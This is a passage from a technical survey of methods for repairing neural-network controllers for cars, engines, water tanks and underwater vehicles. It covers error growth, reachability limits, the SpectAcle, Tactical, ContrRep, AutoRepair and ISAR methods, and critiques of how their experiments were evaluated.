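| 1.0 | 10e | 50e | 100e |
| 1.1 | 15.9e | 1,164e | 137,796e |

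If each step adds a 1 mm error, the difference after five seconds of driving at ten decisions a second is at most 1 cm in the first case, 5 cm in the second and 1.16 m in the third. Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel, which makes the difference smaller.

In real systems, L varies from state to state. Theoretical work such as *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains error growth through stability, or how sensitive a system is to small disturbances. Such analyses often assume that errors grow or shrink at the same rate in every state. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured this rate state by state in twelve simulated robot-arm tasks. Goyal added a small error to one action and calculated how fast the resulting run and an undisturbed one moved apart or together,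 both with the remaining actions fixed in advance and with the network choosing a new action at every step.

Most measurements with fixed actions were too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, errors grew more often than they shrank, and letting the network react rarely turned growth into clear decay. But the growth was much slower than in the last row of the table. With fixed actions, the median rates in three of the tasks would make an error grow by 24% to 50% over 24 steps. Goyal also found that most of the growth came early, so measuring over a short period can greatly overestimate the long-run effect. *DRAP* (2026) uses a similar estimate in training to give more weight to demonstrations in which the robot's motion is likely to amplify an error.

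The old runs don't contain enough information to judge a repair with the formula. If e comes from comparing the two networks on the recorded states, L must be the growth factor of the repaired loop, which nobody has measured yet. If L comes from the original loop, e must hold in the states that the repaired system will visit.

### A small change that makes a stable system unstable

The growth factor itself depends on the network, so a repair can change it. Let x be the car's distance from the centre of its lane. Without steering, x grows by 20% per step, and the controller corrects it by k times x:

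x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − kx(t).

With k = 0.5, each step multiplies x by 0.7, and the car returns to the centre. Suppose a repair meant to fix something else lowers k to 0.15, so that each step multiplies x by 1.05. Starting from x = 1, x falls almost to zero within 50 steps under the original controller but grows to 11.5 under the repaired one.

Comparing outputs on the old run would barely show the problem, because the two actions differ by 0.35x and the original controller quickly makes x very small. Over the 50 recorded steps, the average difference is only 0.023.

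The size of the change also doesn't reliably predict the damage. The system is stable for any k between 0.2 and 2.2. Lowering k from 0.5 to 0.25 does little harm, because x still shrinks by 5% per step, but lowering it by another 0.1, to 0.15, makes the system unstable.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that recorded runs are not always enough to prevent this kind of mistake. They consider networks that learn continuous actions, such as steering angles, from an expert's runs, in systems that are stable both on their own and under the expert's control. In some of these systems, any network whose action is a smooth, deterministic function of the current state can have an error in use that exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

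The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that stabilises it but would not stabilise the other. The recorded runs don't show which system the network is controlling. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not copy the expert. When outputs are discrete, as with words, earlier results show that errors grow at most polynomially with the number of steps. This is one reason experience with repairing language models may not carry over to controllers.

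The theorem is about imitation, but a repair checked only against recorded runs relies on the same kind of evidence. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that ordinary imitation works well if the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the possible states. This is a reason to record runs from disturbed and unusual states, as well as normal ones, when repairing a controller.

### What computation can't settle

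A short formula gives the states from which a car with a fixed braking rule will crash. But exact reachability is undecidable in general for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches, so no algorithm can determine for every such system whether it can reach a given state.

Even for some simple systems, no algorithm can always determine whether the system can reach a given state. A timed automaton is a machine with a finite number of modes and some clocks that all run at the same speed. *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke et al., 1995) proved that adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, makes reachability undecidable. An algorithm exists for systems in which every variable changes at a rate within fixed limits and resets whenever those limits change. A braking car is outside that class because the gap doesn't reset when the brakes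 come on.

Limiting the time makes reachability decidable in some cases. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues, 2011) studies systems whose variables change at rates within fixed limits but need not be reset. If no variable can decrease, an algorithm can decide what is reachable within a given time, although none can without the time limit. If variables can both rise and fall, the problem is undecidable even with the limit, because a system can switch an unlimited number of times in a finite time. A network that makes ten decisions a second makes only 500 in 50 seconds, so its own decisions don't cause this problem, but exact computation may still take far too long.

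Finding the smallest repair is hard even with finitely many states and no continuous motion. *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games* (Gaillard, Patrizi and Perelli, 2023) studies games in which a controller tries to reach a target while an opponent tries to prevent it. A strategy gives one move for each of the controller's states. Finding a winning strategy takes polynomial time, but finding the one that differs from a given losing strategy in the fewest moves is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

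The proof uses a game played on a road map. At each junction, the controller can take an exit and win, or let the opponent move it to a neighbouring junction. The original strategy never takes an exit, so the opponent can move the controller back and forth along one road forever. A winning strategy must take the exit at one or both ends of every road. If four outer junctions connect only to a central one, changing the move at the centre is enough, but three junctions that all connect to each other need two changes. Taking every exit always wins, but finding the fewest exits that cover every road is an NP-complete problem called vertex cover. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) proves the same result from a different graph problem.

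Assuming P does not equal NP, the result rules out a fast general method only for finding the smallest repair. Gaillard and colleagues also give a fast method that repeatedly makes the change that repairs the most states, and in their experiments its results were close to the best possible. *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games via a Graph Quotientation*, by Calamoneri, Gaillard and colleagues, improves the method's speed and accuracy by merging equivalent states first. For a car, changing a few more actions than necessary would often be acceptable if the repaired car is safe.

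### Why many changes are harmless

Feedback can also correct the errors that a repair introduces. If L is below 1, the total difference never exceeds e/(1 − L). In the lane-keeping example with k = 0.5, a constant disturbance of 1 cm per step moves the car at most 3.3 cm from where it would otherwise be.

Seo derives a related upper limit on the probability of failure for robots with a stable feedback loop. This limit depends on the network's prediction error multiplied by the loop's amplification, so strong damping can make up for a less accurate network. The analysis assumes that errors are random and independent from step to step, and Seo notes that these assumptions suit such noise better than a persistent bias. A repair may introduce a bias of this kind by shifting the output in the same direction every time. The limit of e/(1 − L) also covers a constant shift, as long as the repaired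 loop remains stable.

Large errors can even do less harm than small ones if they don't accumulate. In a stable system that Simchowitz and colleagues built to be hard to imitate, sending no control signal caused larger errors at first than the trained networks did. Those errors stopped growing, and sending no signal eventually gave better results than any of the networks.

The braking car has a similar tolerance while it is far from the obstacle. At 60 m and 20 m/s, it has 20 m of margin, and a repair that delays braking by one decision uses only 2 m of it. The same delay at 41 m makes a crash unavoidable.

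## Car, engine and water-tank controllers: scoring weights over time and searching with whole-system tests

To find suspicious weights in an image classifier, a method compares the images the network gets right with those it gets wrong. For a controller, it has to compare whole runs, each of which may contain hundreds of unlabeled decisions. Four methods published between 2023 and 2025 work this way. SpectAcle scores weights, Tactical scores neurons, ContrRep searches for new values for suspicious weights, and AutoRepair looks for better actions and retrains the network on them. Deyun Lyu is the first author of all four papers, and they use largely the same simulated systems, so the results are easier to compare but aren't independent evidence.

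### Four simulated systems

The systems are modeled in Simulink, a program in which engineers build simulations from connected blocks. In the SpectAcle experiments, the water tank model has 11 blocks, and Toyota's model of an engine's fuel control has 153.

| System | The network reads | The network sets | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | The states of both cars | Acceleration | For 50 s, the gap is at least 10 + 1.4 × speed, and the speed is at most 30 |
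| Fuel control | Pedal angle, engine speed, air flow, air-to-fuel ratio | Fuel supply | For 30 s, the air-to-fuel ratio stays within 20% of its target |
| Steam condenser | Steam flow, pressure | Flow of cooling water | From 30 to 35 s, the pressure is between 87 and 87.5 |
| Water tank | Target level, actual level | Water flow | The level is within 0.86 of its target from 4 to 5 s, 9 to 10 s and 14 to 15 s |

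The car and the engine each have a second requirement, which allows a lapse if the controller corrects it quickly. If the gap falls below 12 + 1.4 × speed, it must recover within five seconds. If the air-to-fuel ratio is more than 10% off target, it must return to within 10% in 1.5 seconds.

The networks are tiny by current standards. Most have three or four hidden layers of 5 to 30 neurons, and the methods consider between 18 and 1,800 weights in each. Lyu and colleagues trained most of the networks for SpectAcle by imitation. They ran each plant's existing conventional controller on 10,000 random input signals, recorded its actions and trained a network to copy them. The conventional controllers met the requirements in all of these runs.

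The benchmarks represent problems in which nobody can supply the right action, but in the benchmarks themselves the conventional controller could suggest an action for each state the network visits, as the expert does in DAgger. None of the four papers compares its repairs with this simple alternative.

Each test is one input signal, such as the lead car's acceleration over a whole run. The signal changes in steps, so ten random numbers describe a cruise-control test and three describe a water-tank test. All the methods except AutoRepair use 100 tests for each system.

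### Scoring weights moment by moment

SpectAcle first runs all the tests. It uses every moment of a passing run, but in a failing run it finds when the violation starts and ignores everything after that.

At each of these moments, it computes the forward impact of every weight (the weight's contribution to the output) as Arachne does for a single image. Unlike Arachne, it sums the absolute values of a neuron's inputs so that positive and negative inputs can't cancel out. It then marks the k weights with the largest impact in each hidden layer as relevant at that moment.

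At each moment, the method treats a weight as either relevant or not, just as a line of code either runs or doesn't. For each weight, it counts the passing and failing moments at which the weight was relevant and those at which it wasn't. It treats every decision before a violation as part of the failure, because it can't distinguish the good decisions from the bad ones.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two weights in one layer and k = 1. One run passes, and the other starts to violate the requirement at its third moment. These are the forward impacts:

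| Run | Weight | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Passing | B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Failing | A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | not used |
| Failing | B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 | not used |

In the passing run, which supplies four moments, weight A is relevant at three and weight B at one. In the failing run, which supplies three, B is relevant at all of them and A at none. SpectAcle counts each failing moment as 4/3 so that both runs have the same influence. B's failing count is therefore 3 × 4/3 = 4, and A's is 0.

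One of the five formulas tested, Jaccard, turns these counts into a score:

score = (relevant failing moments) / (all failing moments + relevant passing moments).

Weight A scores 0 / (4 + 3) = 0, and weight B scores 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so B is the suspicious one. The scores depend heavily on k. With k = 2, both weights would be relevant at every moment and would score 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5.

A second version of SpectAcle gives more importance to moments close to the violation. If the violation starts at time τ, a failing moment at time t has the importance

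0.54 − 0.46 × cos(πt/τ),

which rises from 0.08 at the start of the run to 1 at the violation. The three failing moments in the example would have importances of 0.08, 0.54 and 1, which the method scales so that they still add up to 4. A weight relevant only at the last of them would then have a failing count of 2.47 instead of 1.33.

### How well SpectAcle finds planted faults

To test whether the scores find faulty weights, Lyu and colleagues planted the faults themselves. They started with 13 combinations of network and requirement that passed all 100 tests. For each weight, they tried up to 20 random new values and kept one if the altered network passed between 10% and 90% of the tests. They combined these single faults into sets of two to five. This produced 6,067 faulty networks, 574 of them with a single altered weight.

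For 11 of the 13 combinations, they kept a set of faults only if the merged network passed fewer tests than either of the two faulty networks it was made from, so undoing either merged part always raises the pass rate. The controller benchmarks therefore contain few faults that mask one another, like those Faro and colleagues planted, and this makes the benchmarks easier for a method that judges weights one at a time.

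SpectAcle ranks the weights from most to least suspicious. The main measure is the share of altered weights found above a cutoff in the ranking, averaged over cutoffs up to 20% of all weights (the area under the curve). A random ranking scores about 0.1, because the share it finds rises on average from 0 to 20% as the cutoff rises to 20%. A perfect ranking would score close to 1 in the larger networks.

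The next table shows six of the 13 combinations. It uses the version of SpectAcle that did best overall, which emphasises later moments and has a fairly small k. The simpler version counts a weight as relevant whenever it has any impact, which is closer to how DeepFault treats neurons.

| System | SpectAcle | Simpler version | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, smaller network, second requirement | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
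| Cruise control, larger network, second requirement | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Fuel control, smaller network, second requirement | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Fuel control, larger network, first requirement | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Steam condenser, larger network | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Water tank, larger network | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Across all 13 combinations, this version of SpectAcle scored between 0.15 and 0.61, with a median of 0.28. It was always better than random choice, but a typical list still missed most of the altered weights.

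Most of the weights in such a list are also false alarms, partly because a list of 90 weights can contain at most five altered ones. For the larger cruise controller and its first requirement, an average of 96.8% of the listed weights were unaltered, compared with 97.2% for random choice. A perfect ranking would give 86.0%.

Emphasising later moments gave a better result in 62.9% of comparisons and a worse one in 31.8%. This may be because failing runs differ most from passing ones just before the violation, which would make the weights easier to tell apart at that point. The result is compatible with the braking example, where the last 20 decisions were all correct. The experiment tests only whether the method finds the altered weight, not whether it finds the bad decision, and the weight stays altered throughout the run.

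The scoring itself is cheap. Simulating 100 tests took about five minutes on average, and computing the scores took another four.

### Scoring neurons by patterns over time

For each run, Tactical records whether each neuron's output shows a chosen pattern, either before the violation in a failing run or at any time in a passing run. Lyu and colleagues tested eight patterns. They reasoned that a control action often lasts for a while, so the way a neuron's output changes over time may reveal its part in that action better than its value at one moment.

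Suppose we read a neuron's output every half second and get 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.45. The threshold is 0.5 and the time window is one second.

| Pattern | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | Above the threshold at some moment | Yes |
| High in its layer | Among the layer's k highest outputs at some moment | Depends on the other neurons |
| Persistently high | Above the threshold for a whole window | No |
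| Persistently high in its layer | Among the layer's k highest outputs for a whole window | Depends on the other neurons |
| Large rise | Rises by more than the threshold within a window | Yes, by 0.8 |
| Large fall | Falls by more than the threshold within a window | No, by only 0.45 |
| Steady rise | Rises throughout a window | Yes |
| Steady fall | Falls throughout a window | Yes |

Tactical counts the passing and failing runs in which each neuron shows the pattern, then applies the same kind of formula as SpectAcle. However, it doesn't correct for run length. A failing run ends at the violation, so a neuron has less time to show the pattern than in a passing run.

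The experiments used 3,504 networks with one to three planted faults, based on 12 combinations of network and requirement. Lyu and colleagues used 716 to choose thresholds and windows, and the other 2,788 to test the patterns. The large-rise pattern did best overall, with an average area under the curve of 0.21 over the 12 combinations, against about 0.1 for random choice again.

The method nearly failed in two cases, which the averages don't show. On the smaller cruise controller's second requirement, the eight patterns scored between 0.08 and 0.11, and three of them did worse than random choice. On the larger condenser network, five of the eight scored about 0.10. Three of those five had exactly the same score, as would be expected if nearly every neuron showed the pattern in every run, because the method would then have nothing to compare.

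SpectAcle had one of its best results on a condenser network of the same size, so faults in such a network can be found. The two experiments planted different faults, and one ranked weights while the other ranked neurons, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, the large gap suggests that Tactical's yes-or-no record discards useful information about how often and how strongly a neuron acted.

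The best formula also differs between the two methods. Tarantula was the worst of five formulas for SpectAcle but the best of seven for Tactical. Kulczynski2, the best for SpectAcle, beat only two others for Tactical. The SpectAcle paper attributes its result to the importance of failing runs, while the Tactical paper attributes its own to the importance of passing runs. Each explanation may hold for its own method, but an engineer with a new controller couldn't tell in advance which formula to use.

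### Searching with whole-system tests

ContrRep takes a list of suspicious weights and searches for better values with differential evolution, the method Arachne uses. Each candidate is a set of new values for all the weights on the list. ContrRep puts these values into the network, simulates the whole system on every test, and uses the share of tests that pass as the candidate's fitness.

A pass counts the same whether or not the test passed before, so a candidate that repairs three tests and breaks two counts as an improvement. A run that still fails gets no partial credit for a better robustness value.

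ContrRep lets each weight vary only between half and twice its current value, so no weight can change sign. If a fault changed a weight from 0.5 to −0.8, the search can only move it between −1.6 and −0.4. It can't restore the original value, so it has to make up for the fault by changing other weights.

Lyu and colleagues tested the search separately from localisation. In each of four working controllers, they changed ten weights to random values and kept the result if it passed fewer than 60 of 100 tests. They then gave ContrRep the ten altered weights, either alone or together with two or four unaltered ones, to imitate the errors of a localisation method. Here are the average shares of tests passed after ten searches:

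| Controller | Before repair | Ten altered weights | Plus two others | Plus four others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 450 weights | 20% | 80.6% | 83.8% | 91.5% |
| Cruise control, 1,800 weights | 24% | 80.5% | 81.4% | 73.2% |
| Fuel control, 450 weights | 52% | 71.6% | 78.0% | 82.6% |
| Fuel control, 675 weights | 35% | 72.9% | 43.8% | 59.6% |

Even with a perfect list, no average reached 81%, although the controller would pass every test if those ten weights had their original values. One reason may be that the limits on the search can exclude those values.

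Wrongly suspected weights had mixed effects. Two of them cut the result for the larger fuel controller from 72.9% to 43.8%, but four lowered it less than two did. On the smaller networks, extra weights helped. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the number of candidates, which grew from 50 to 70 as the list grew from 10 to 14 weights. Extra weights may also have given the search more ways to compensate for the fault, as seems to happen in image classifiers. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the list and the number of candidates grew together.

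On the cruise controllers, the repairs broke almost none of the tests that had passed before. On the larger fuel controller, they broke 16% with a perfect list, 35% with two extra weights and 36% with four. With two extra weights, the search repaired about 21 of the 65 failing tests and broke about 12 of the 35 passing ones. (With four, the paper's figures for repaired and broken tests imply a pass rate of 46.4%, not the 59.6% it reports.)

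ContrRep's only safeguard against such damage is counting passes. *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) makes keeping earlier successes part of the repair problem.

The search also takes a lot of computation. With 50 candidates, 50 rounds and 100 tests, it needs 250,000 simulations, and with 70 candidates it needs 350,000. In the AutoRepair experiments, one simulation of a car or an engine took 1.4 to 2.5 seconds. At that speed, running 250,000 simulations one after another would take four to seven days for a network of a few hundred weights.

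A faster version of ContrRep uses robustness values to skip some tests. It sorts the failing tests from the mildest violation to the worst and stops at the first one the candidate doesn't repair, assuming the worse ones fail too. It then sorts the passing tests from the narrowest pass to the safest and stops at the first one that still passes, assuming all safer ones do too.

Suppose three failing tests have robustness values of −0.1, −0.5 and −2, and three passing tests have values of 0.2, 1 and 3. A candidate repairs the first failing test but not the second, so the third counts as a failure. It breaks the first passing test but not the second, so the third counts as a pass. The estimated fitness is 3 out of 6 after four simulations.

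The faster version needed between 40,000 and 175,000 simulations. Its repairs were usually somewhat worse, and on the larger fuel controller with a perfect list, the pass rate fell from 72.9% to 50.7%. But on the larger cruise controller with a perfect list, it did slightly better than the full search (83.3% against 80.5%). The full search had found candidates that repaired severe violations but not mild ones, and it didn't improve them further. The shortcut assumes that severe violations are always harder to repair than mild ones, which wasn't true here. It still helped, because ignoring those candidates' successes on severe violations favoured others that turned out better.

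### Finding better actions and retraining on them

AutoRepair works out what the controller should have done in each failing run, then trains the network to do it, without ranking any weights. In the cruise-control example from the introduction, the car brakes earlier in the corrected run.

For each failing run, AutoRepair searches for a replacement stretch of the control signal, defined by a start time, an end time and four values joined by straight lines. The original controller runs until the replacement starts and takes over again when it ends. The replacement must start no later than the violation but can start much earlier, so in the braking example it could begin before the car enters the losing set.

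The search uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary method for problems with several goals, to find a replacement that makes the robustness value as high as possible while changing the original signal as little as possible. These goals conflict, so the result is a Pareto front of possible corrections. Lyu and colleagues tried three ways to choose from it: taking the correction that only just meets the requirement, the one closest to the original signal, or a random one that meets the requirement. If the corrected run later violates the requirement again, AutoRepair repeats the process. It then adds the corrected run's states and actions to the training data.

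The method collected failures from 10,000 runs per system, and Lyu and colleagues tested the retrained networks on 1,000 new runs. The safety limits differ slightly from those in the other experiments. The table shows the share of new runs that met the requirement.

| Controller | Original | Just meets the requirement | Closest to the original | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4% | 76.0% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
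| Cruise control 2 | 84.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 72.3% |
| Fuel control 1 | 85.4% | 83.7% | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| Fuel control 2 | 85.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Water tank 1 | 84.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 92.5% |
| Water tank 2 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.1% |

The results improved in 12 of the 18 cases and got worse in six. None of the three ways of choosing corrections worked for all six controllers. In the worst case, a cruise controller's failure rate rose from 2.6% of runs to 24%. An engineer could still try all three and keep the one that did best on the 10,000 original inputs. For every controller, that choice also did best on the new inputs and improved on the original network.

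AutoRepair corrects each run separately, so its training data can contain conflicting actions for similar states, which makes the losses less surprising. Every corrected run is safe in simulation, but the retrained network may not reproduce it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the quality of the retraining may also have contributed. They didn't retrain the networks without the corrections for comparison, so some of the gains and losses may come from retraining itself.

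They also checked measures such as distance travelled, comfort and average error, and found mostly small changes, though the second fuel controller's average error got worse. Correcting one failing run took between 3 and 11 minutes. Correcting all 1,800 of the second cruise controller's failing runs would take about 12 days on one machine.

### Perfect scores and missing comparisons

The results that look strongest come from combining localisation with ContrRep. For SpectAcle, Lyu and colleagues chose 12 networks with one, three or five altered weights. After repair, 11 of them passed all 100 tests. The other, a fuel controller with five altered weights, improved from 53% to 82%.

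However, the experiment gave the search unusually good lists. For each network, the researchers compared the lists from every version of SpectAcle and picked the shortest one that contained all the altered weights. They could do this only because they already knew which weights were faulty. The experiment therefore shows that ContrRep can use a good list, but leaves open whether SpectAcle would provide one in practice.

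The Tactical experiment is more realistic because it used the pattern (the large rise) and the formula (Tarantula) that had done best overall. ContrRep could change every weight of the neurons that Tactical selected. All 12 networks with planted faults, which had started between 12% and 85%, reached 100%. Six networks whose faults came from training also reached 100%, after starting between 53% and 89%.

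Neither paper repeats the repairs with randomly chosen weights or neurons. Lyu and colleagues compared Tactical's rankings with random ones, but did not compare the resulting repairs. A neuron in these networks typically has 15 incoming weights, so even a few random neurons would give the search dozens of weights to adjust. All 18 repairs succeeded, so there are no failures to suggest that the choice of neurons mattered.

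One result suggests that the choice of neurons may not have mattered much. On the larger condenser network, the large-rise pattern scored 0.0997, no better than random choice, yet all three repairs of that network reached 100%, up from 82%, 12% and 17%. Tactical may still have ranked the right neurons highly in these cases, since the score is an average over many faults and seven formulas. But the repairs could also have succeeded because many different sets of neurons gave the search enough control.

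ContrRep's own experiment is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the search mainly needs a precise list. With a perfect list of ten altered weights, the search reached only 72% to 81% on average, but with all the weights of the neurons that Tactical selected, it reached 100% every time. The comparison isn't direct, because the networks in the Tactical experiment had at most three planted faults, which are probably easier to repair than ten.

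A second problem is that the repair and its evaluation use the same 100 tests. The search keeps the candidate that passes the most tests, and the reported result is the share of them that it passes. SpectAcle and Tactical had already used these tests to rank the weights and neurons. A score of 100% therefore does not show that the controller is safe in new runs.

The difference could be large. A controller that fails in 2% of all possible runs has a 13% chance of passing all 100 random tests (0.98^100). The search in the Tactical experiment evaluated up to 2,000 candidates on the same tests and kept the best, so it could easily have picked one that did well by luck. AutoRepair's 1,000 new runs are better evidence, even though the results are less impressive.

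A planted fault has a known location, so researchers can use it to check whether a ranking is right. But it also guarantees that a small repair exists, because restoring the altered weights makes the network pass every test again. A fault from poor training may have no small repair, since training may leave small errors in every weight. The six networks with training faults are therefore better evidence that a search over selected neurons can improve a controller. They can't show whether Tactical selected the right neurons, because nobody knows which particular neurons, if any, were responsible.

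Training these six networks again was also an easier remedy. Lyu and colleagues had obtained them by trying different network sizes and training algorithms until the result failed some tests. For four of the six, a network with the same layers had passed all 100 tests after a different training run. With 40 candidates and 50 rounds, each repair could take up to 200,000 simulations, and the paper doesn't compare that with training the network again.

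## An underwater vehicle: repairing failures without losing what already worked

ContrRep accepts a change that repairs three failing tests and breaks two passing ones. The owner of a controller already in use may care more about the two that broke, because people rely on the controller in those situations. *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) began a line of work that repairs controllers without ranking weights. Its method looks for the outputs responsible for one failed run. A later method, ISAR, looks at which starting states lead to failure and tries to make the controller succeed from those states without making it fail from the others.

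### Which outputs caused the failure?

Causal repair treats the controller as a table. Each row covers a small range of states and gives the controller's output for those states. Filling in the table only requires running the controller, so the method also works when a supplier keeps the network secret.

To decide which rows caused a violation, Lu and colleagues use Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause. A set of outputs is a cause if it meets three conditions:

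1. The controller gave these outputs, and the violation happened.
2. Different outputs in these rows would have prevented the violation.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Suppose a table has three rows, for a car that is far from an obstacle, midway or near. The car stops in time only if it brakes in at least two of these zones. The controller coasts in the first two zones and brakes only in the last, so the car crashes. Coasting far away and coasting midway are each a cause, because braking in either zone would have prevented the crash. The two together are not a cause, because changing either one is enough.

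If the controller coasted in all three zones, changing one row would not prevent the crash. Under the full definition, each row can still be a cause, because other rows may change as background circumstances, provided those changes alone would not prevent the crash. Causal repair doesn't use this option, so here it would search for a pair of rows.

### Searching for a smaller change

The method needs an exact simulation of the system and one starting state from which the controller fails. It divides the states and outputs into cells to form a table, then makes the cells smaller until the table leads to the same failure as the network.

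It then encodes each output as yes-or-no answers to whether the output is at least level 1, at least level 2, and so on. With four levels, level 2 becomes 1100, level 3 becomes 1110 and level 4 becomes 1111. Moving from level 2 to level 3 flips one answer and moving from level 2 to level 4 flips two, so larger changes flip more answers.

The search fills the whole table with random outputs and simulates the run, repeating this until a table meets the requirement. It then moves the outputs back towards their original values, one at a time, keeping each change only if the run still succeeds. The search reports the rows that still differ from the original as the cause, and their new outputs as the repair.

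In the three-zone example, the original table is coast, coast, brake. Suppose the random search finds brake, brake, coast. The method then tries to restore each row:

| Row restored | Table tested | Result | Table kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | coast, brake, coast | Crash | brake, brake, coast |
| Midway | brake, coast, coast | Crash | brake, brake, coast |
| Near | brake, brake, brake | Stops in time | brake, brake, brake |

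The final table differs from the original in two rows, although changing either one alone would have been enough. A second pass would reveal this, but the published procedure includes only one pass. Lu and colleagues offer a proof that the result is always a smallest set of changes, but this example contradicts it.

### Causal repair of Mountain Car

The experiment used Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car must climb out of a valley within 110 steps. With position x, velocity v and throttle u between −1 and 1, the velocity changes by

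0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3x)

at each step. Gravity on the steepest slope is stronger than the engine, so the car has to back up the opposite hill first to gain momentum. The network failed to do this from a standing start near the bottom.

The table had 252 rows, from 18 ranges of position and 14 of velocity, and 20 output levels. The search found three tables that worked, and all three still worked after the method moved them back towards the original. Moving one of them back took 2.5 hours, or 1.4 hours with a faster binary search, and simulation took almost all of that time.

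One repair differed from the original controller in 153 of the table's 252 rows. A run of 110 steps can't use more than 110 rows, so at least 43 of these changes had no effect on the repaired run. The reported cause was therefore not minimal here either.

If 3,838 random tables in a row don't work, there is 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of all tables would, which is taken as a sign that the cause lies outside the controller. But there are 20^252 possible tables, and 0.1% of them is still more than 10^324. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which makes a failed search weak evidence that the controller was not at fault.

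A successful search guarantees that the failed run now meets the requirement if the simulation is exact. Kresse and colleagues note that this guarantee doesn't cover all runs from a region of starting states. The unnecessary changes add to the risk that other runs fail, because a run from another starting state may use those rows. The search also produces a replacement table and leaves the network unchanged, so the fault returns if the owner uses the network elsewhere.

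### Protecting what already works

In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu and colleagues consider all the starting states together. Their repair-with-preservation problem asks for a controller that still succeeds wherever the original did, and that also succeeds from as many other starting states as possible. If P and P′ are the sets of starting states from which the original and repaired controllers succeed, the problem is to

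maximise the size of P′, subject to P ⊆ P′.

The original controller always satisfies the constraint, so the worst acceptable outcome is no change.

There are infinitely many starting states, so their method, Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR), divides them into small regions. It runs 100 simulations from random states in each region and also applies Verisig, a program that over-approximates the reachable set. This gives three kinds of region:

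- **Verified:** Verisig proves that every run from the region succeeds. ISAR protects these regions.
- **Failing:** at least one of the 100 simulated runs fails. ISAR tries to repair these regions.
- **Unproven:** no simulated run fails, but Verisig can't prove that all runs succeed. ISAR neither protects nor repairs these regions.

ISAR works on one failing region at a time. It tries to maximise

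score = (average robustness value of the region's failing runs) + λ × (average logarithm of the robustness values of the protected runs).

The second part is a barrier, a penalty that grows quickly as a protected run approaches failure. The logarithm is 0 for a robustness value of 1, −2.3 for 0.1 and −4.6 for 0.01. The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so ISAR uses a very low value, such as −1,000, for a run that fails. A larger λ favours protection over repair, and λ is 1 in the experiments.

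The full procedure has five steps:

1. Verify and simulate all the regions.
2. Choose the failing region with the highest average robustness value, since it should be the easiest to repair.
3. Add a small random number to every weight and bias, and compute the new score. Repeat this 100 times, each time keeping or rejecting the change.
4. Simulate the remaining failing regions again, and protect any that no longer have a failing run.
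5. Return to step 2 until no failing region is left or progress stalls, then run Verisig again.

Step 3 uses simulated annealing to choose which changes to keep. It keeps any change that raises the score, and keeps a change that lowers it by d with probability exp(−d/τ). (Both papers on ISAR print this formula with the wrong sign, which would give probabilities above 1.) The temperature τ starts at 1 and falls by 5% after each attempt. A change that lowers the score by 0.1 has a 90% chance of being kept at the start, a 27% chance after 50 attempts and almost no chance at the end. Keeping some bad changes early on helps the search leave a solution that is better than its immediate neighbours but not the best overall.

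ISAR also rejects any change that makes a protected run fail, regardless of the score. This rule probably protects these runs more than the barrier does. The underwater vehicle started with 141 verified regions, or 14,100 protected runs, so if the robustness value of one run falls from 1 to 0.01, the average logarithm falls by only 0.0003. The barrier has a noticeable effect only when many runs lose some robustness.

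### Results for the underwater vehicle and Mountain Car

The underwater vehicle scans a pipe and must stay between 10 and 50 m from it for 30 seconds. A network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons reads the vehicle's heading and distance and outputs a turning angle. The vehicle starts 12 to 22 m away, and a grid with steps of 0.1 m and one degree of heading divides the starting states into 2,000 regions. At its fixed speed of 0.49 m/s, the vehicle travels less than 15 m in 30 seconds, so it can fail only by coming closer than 10 m.

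For Mountain Car, Lu and colleagues repaired a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons across 900 regions of starting position and velocity. The next table includes results for simulated annealing without the barrier or the rule that protects earlier successes.

| System and method | Verified | Unproven | Failing | Verified regions lost | Failing regions repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, before repair | 141 | 963 | 896 | – | – |
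| Vehicle, no protection | 132 | 1,702 | 166 | 9 | 730 (81.4%) |
| Vehicle, ISAR | 173 | 1,661 | 166 | 0 | 730 (81.4%) |
| Mountain Car, before repair | 366 | 11 | 523 | – | – |
| Mountain Car, no protection | 485 | 52 | 363 | 29 | 189 (36.1%) |
| Mountain Car, ISAR | 469 | 21 | 410 | 0 | 123 (23.5%) |

ISAR kept every proof on both systems. But "repaired" means only that none of the 100 simulated runs from a region fails any more, and ISAR, like ContrRep, used the same tests to guide its search.

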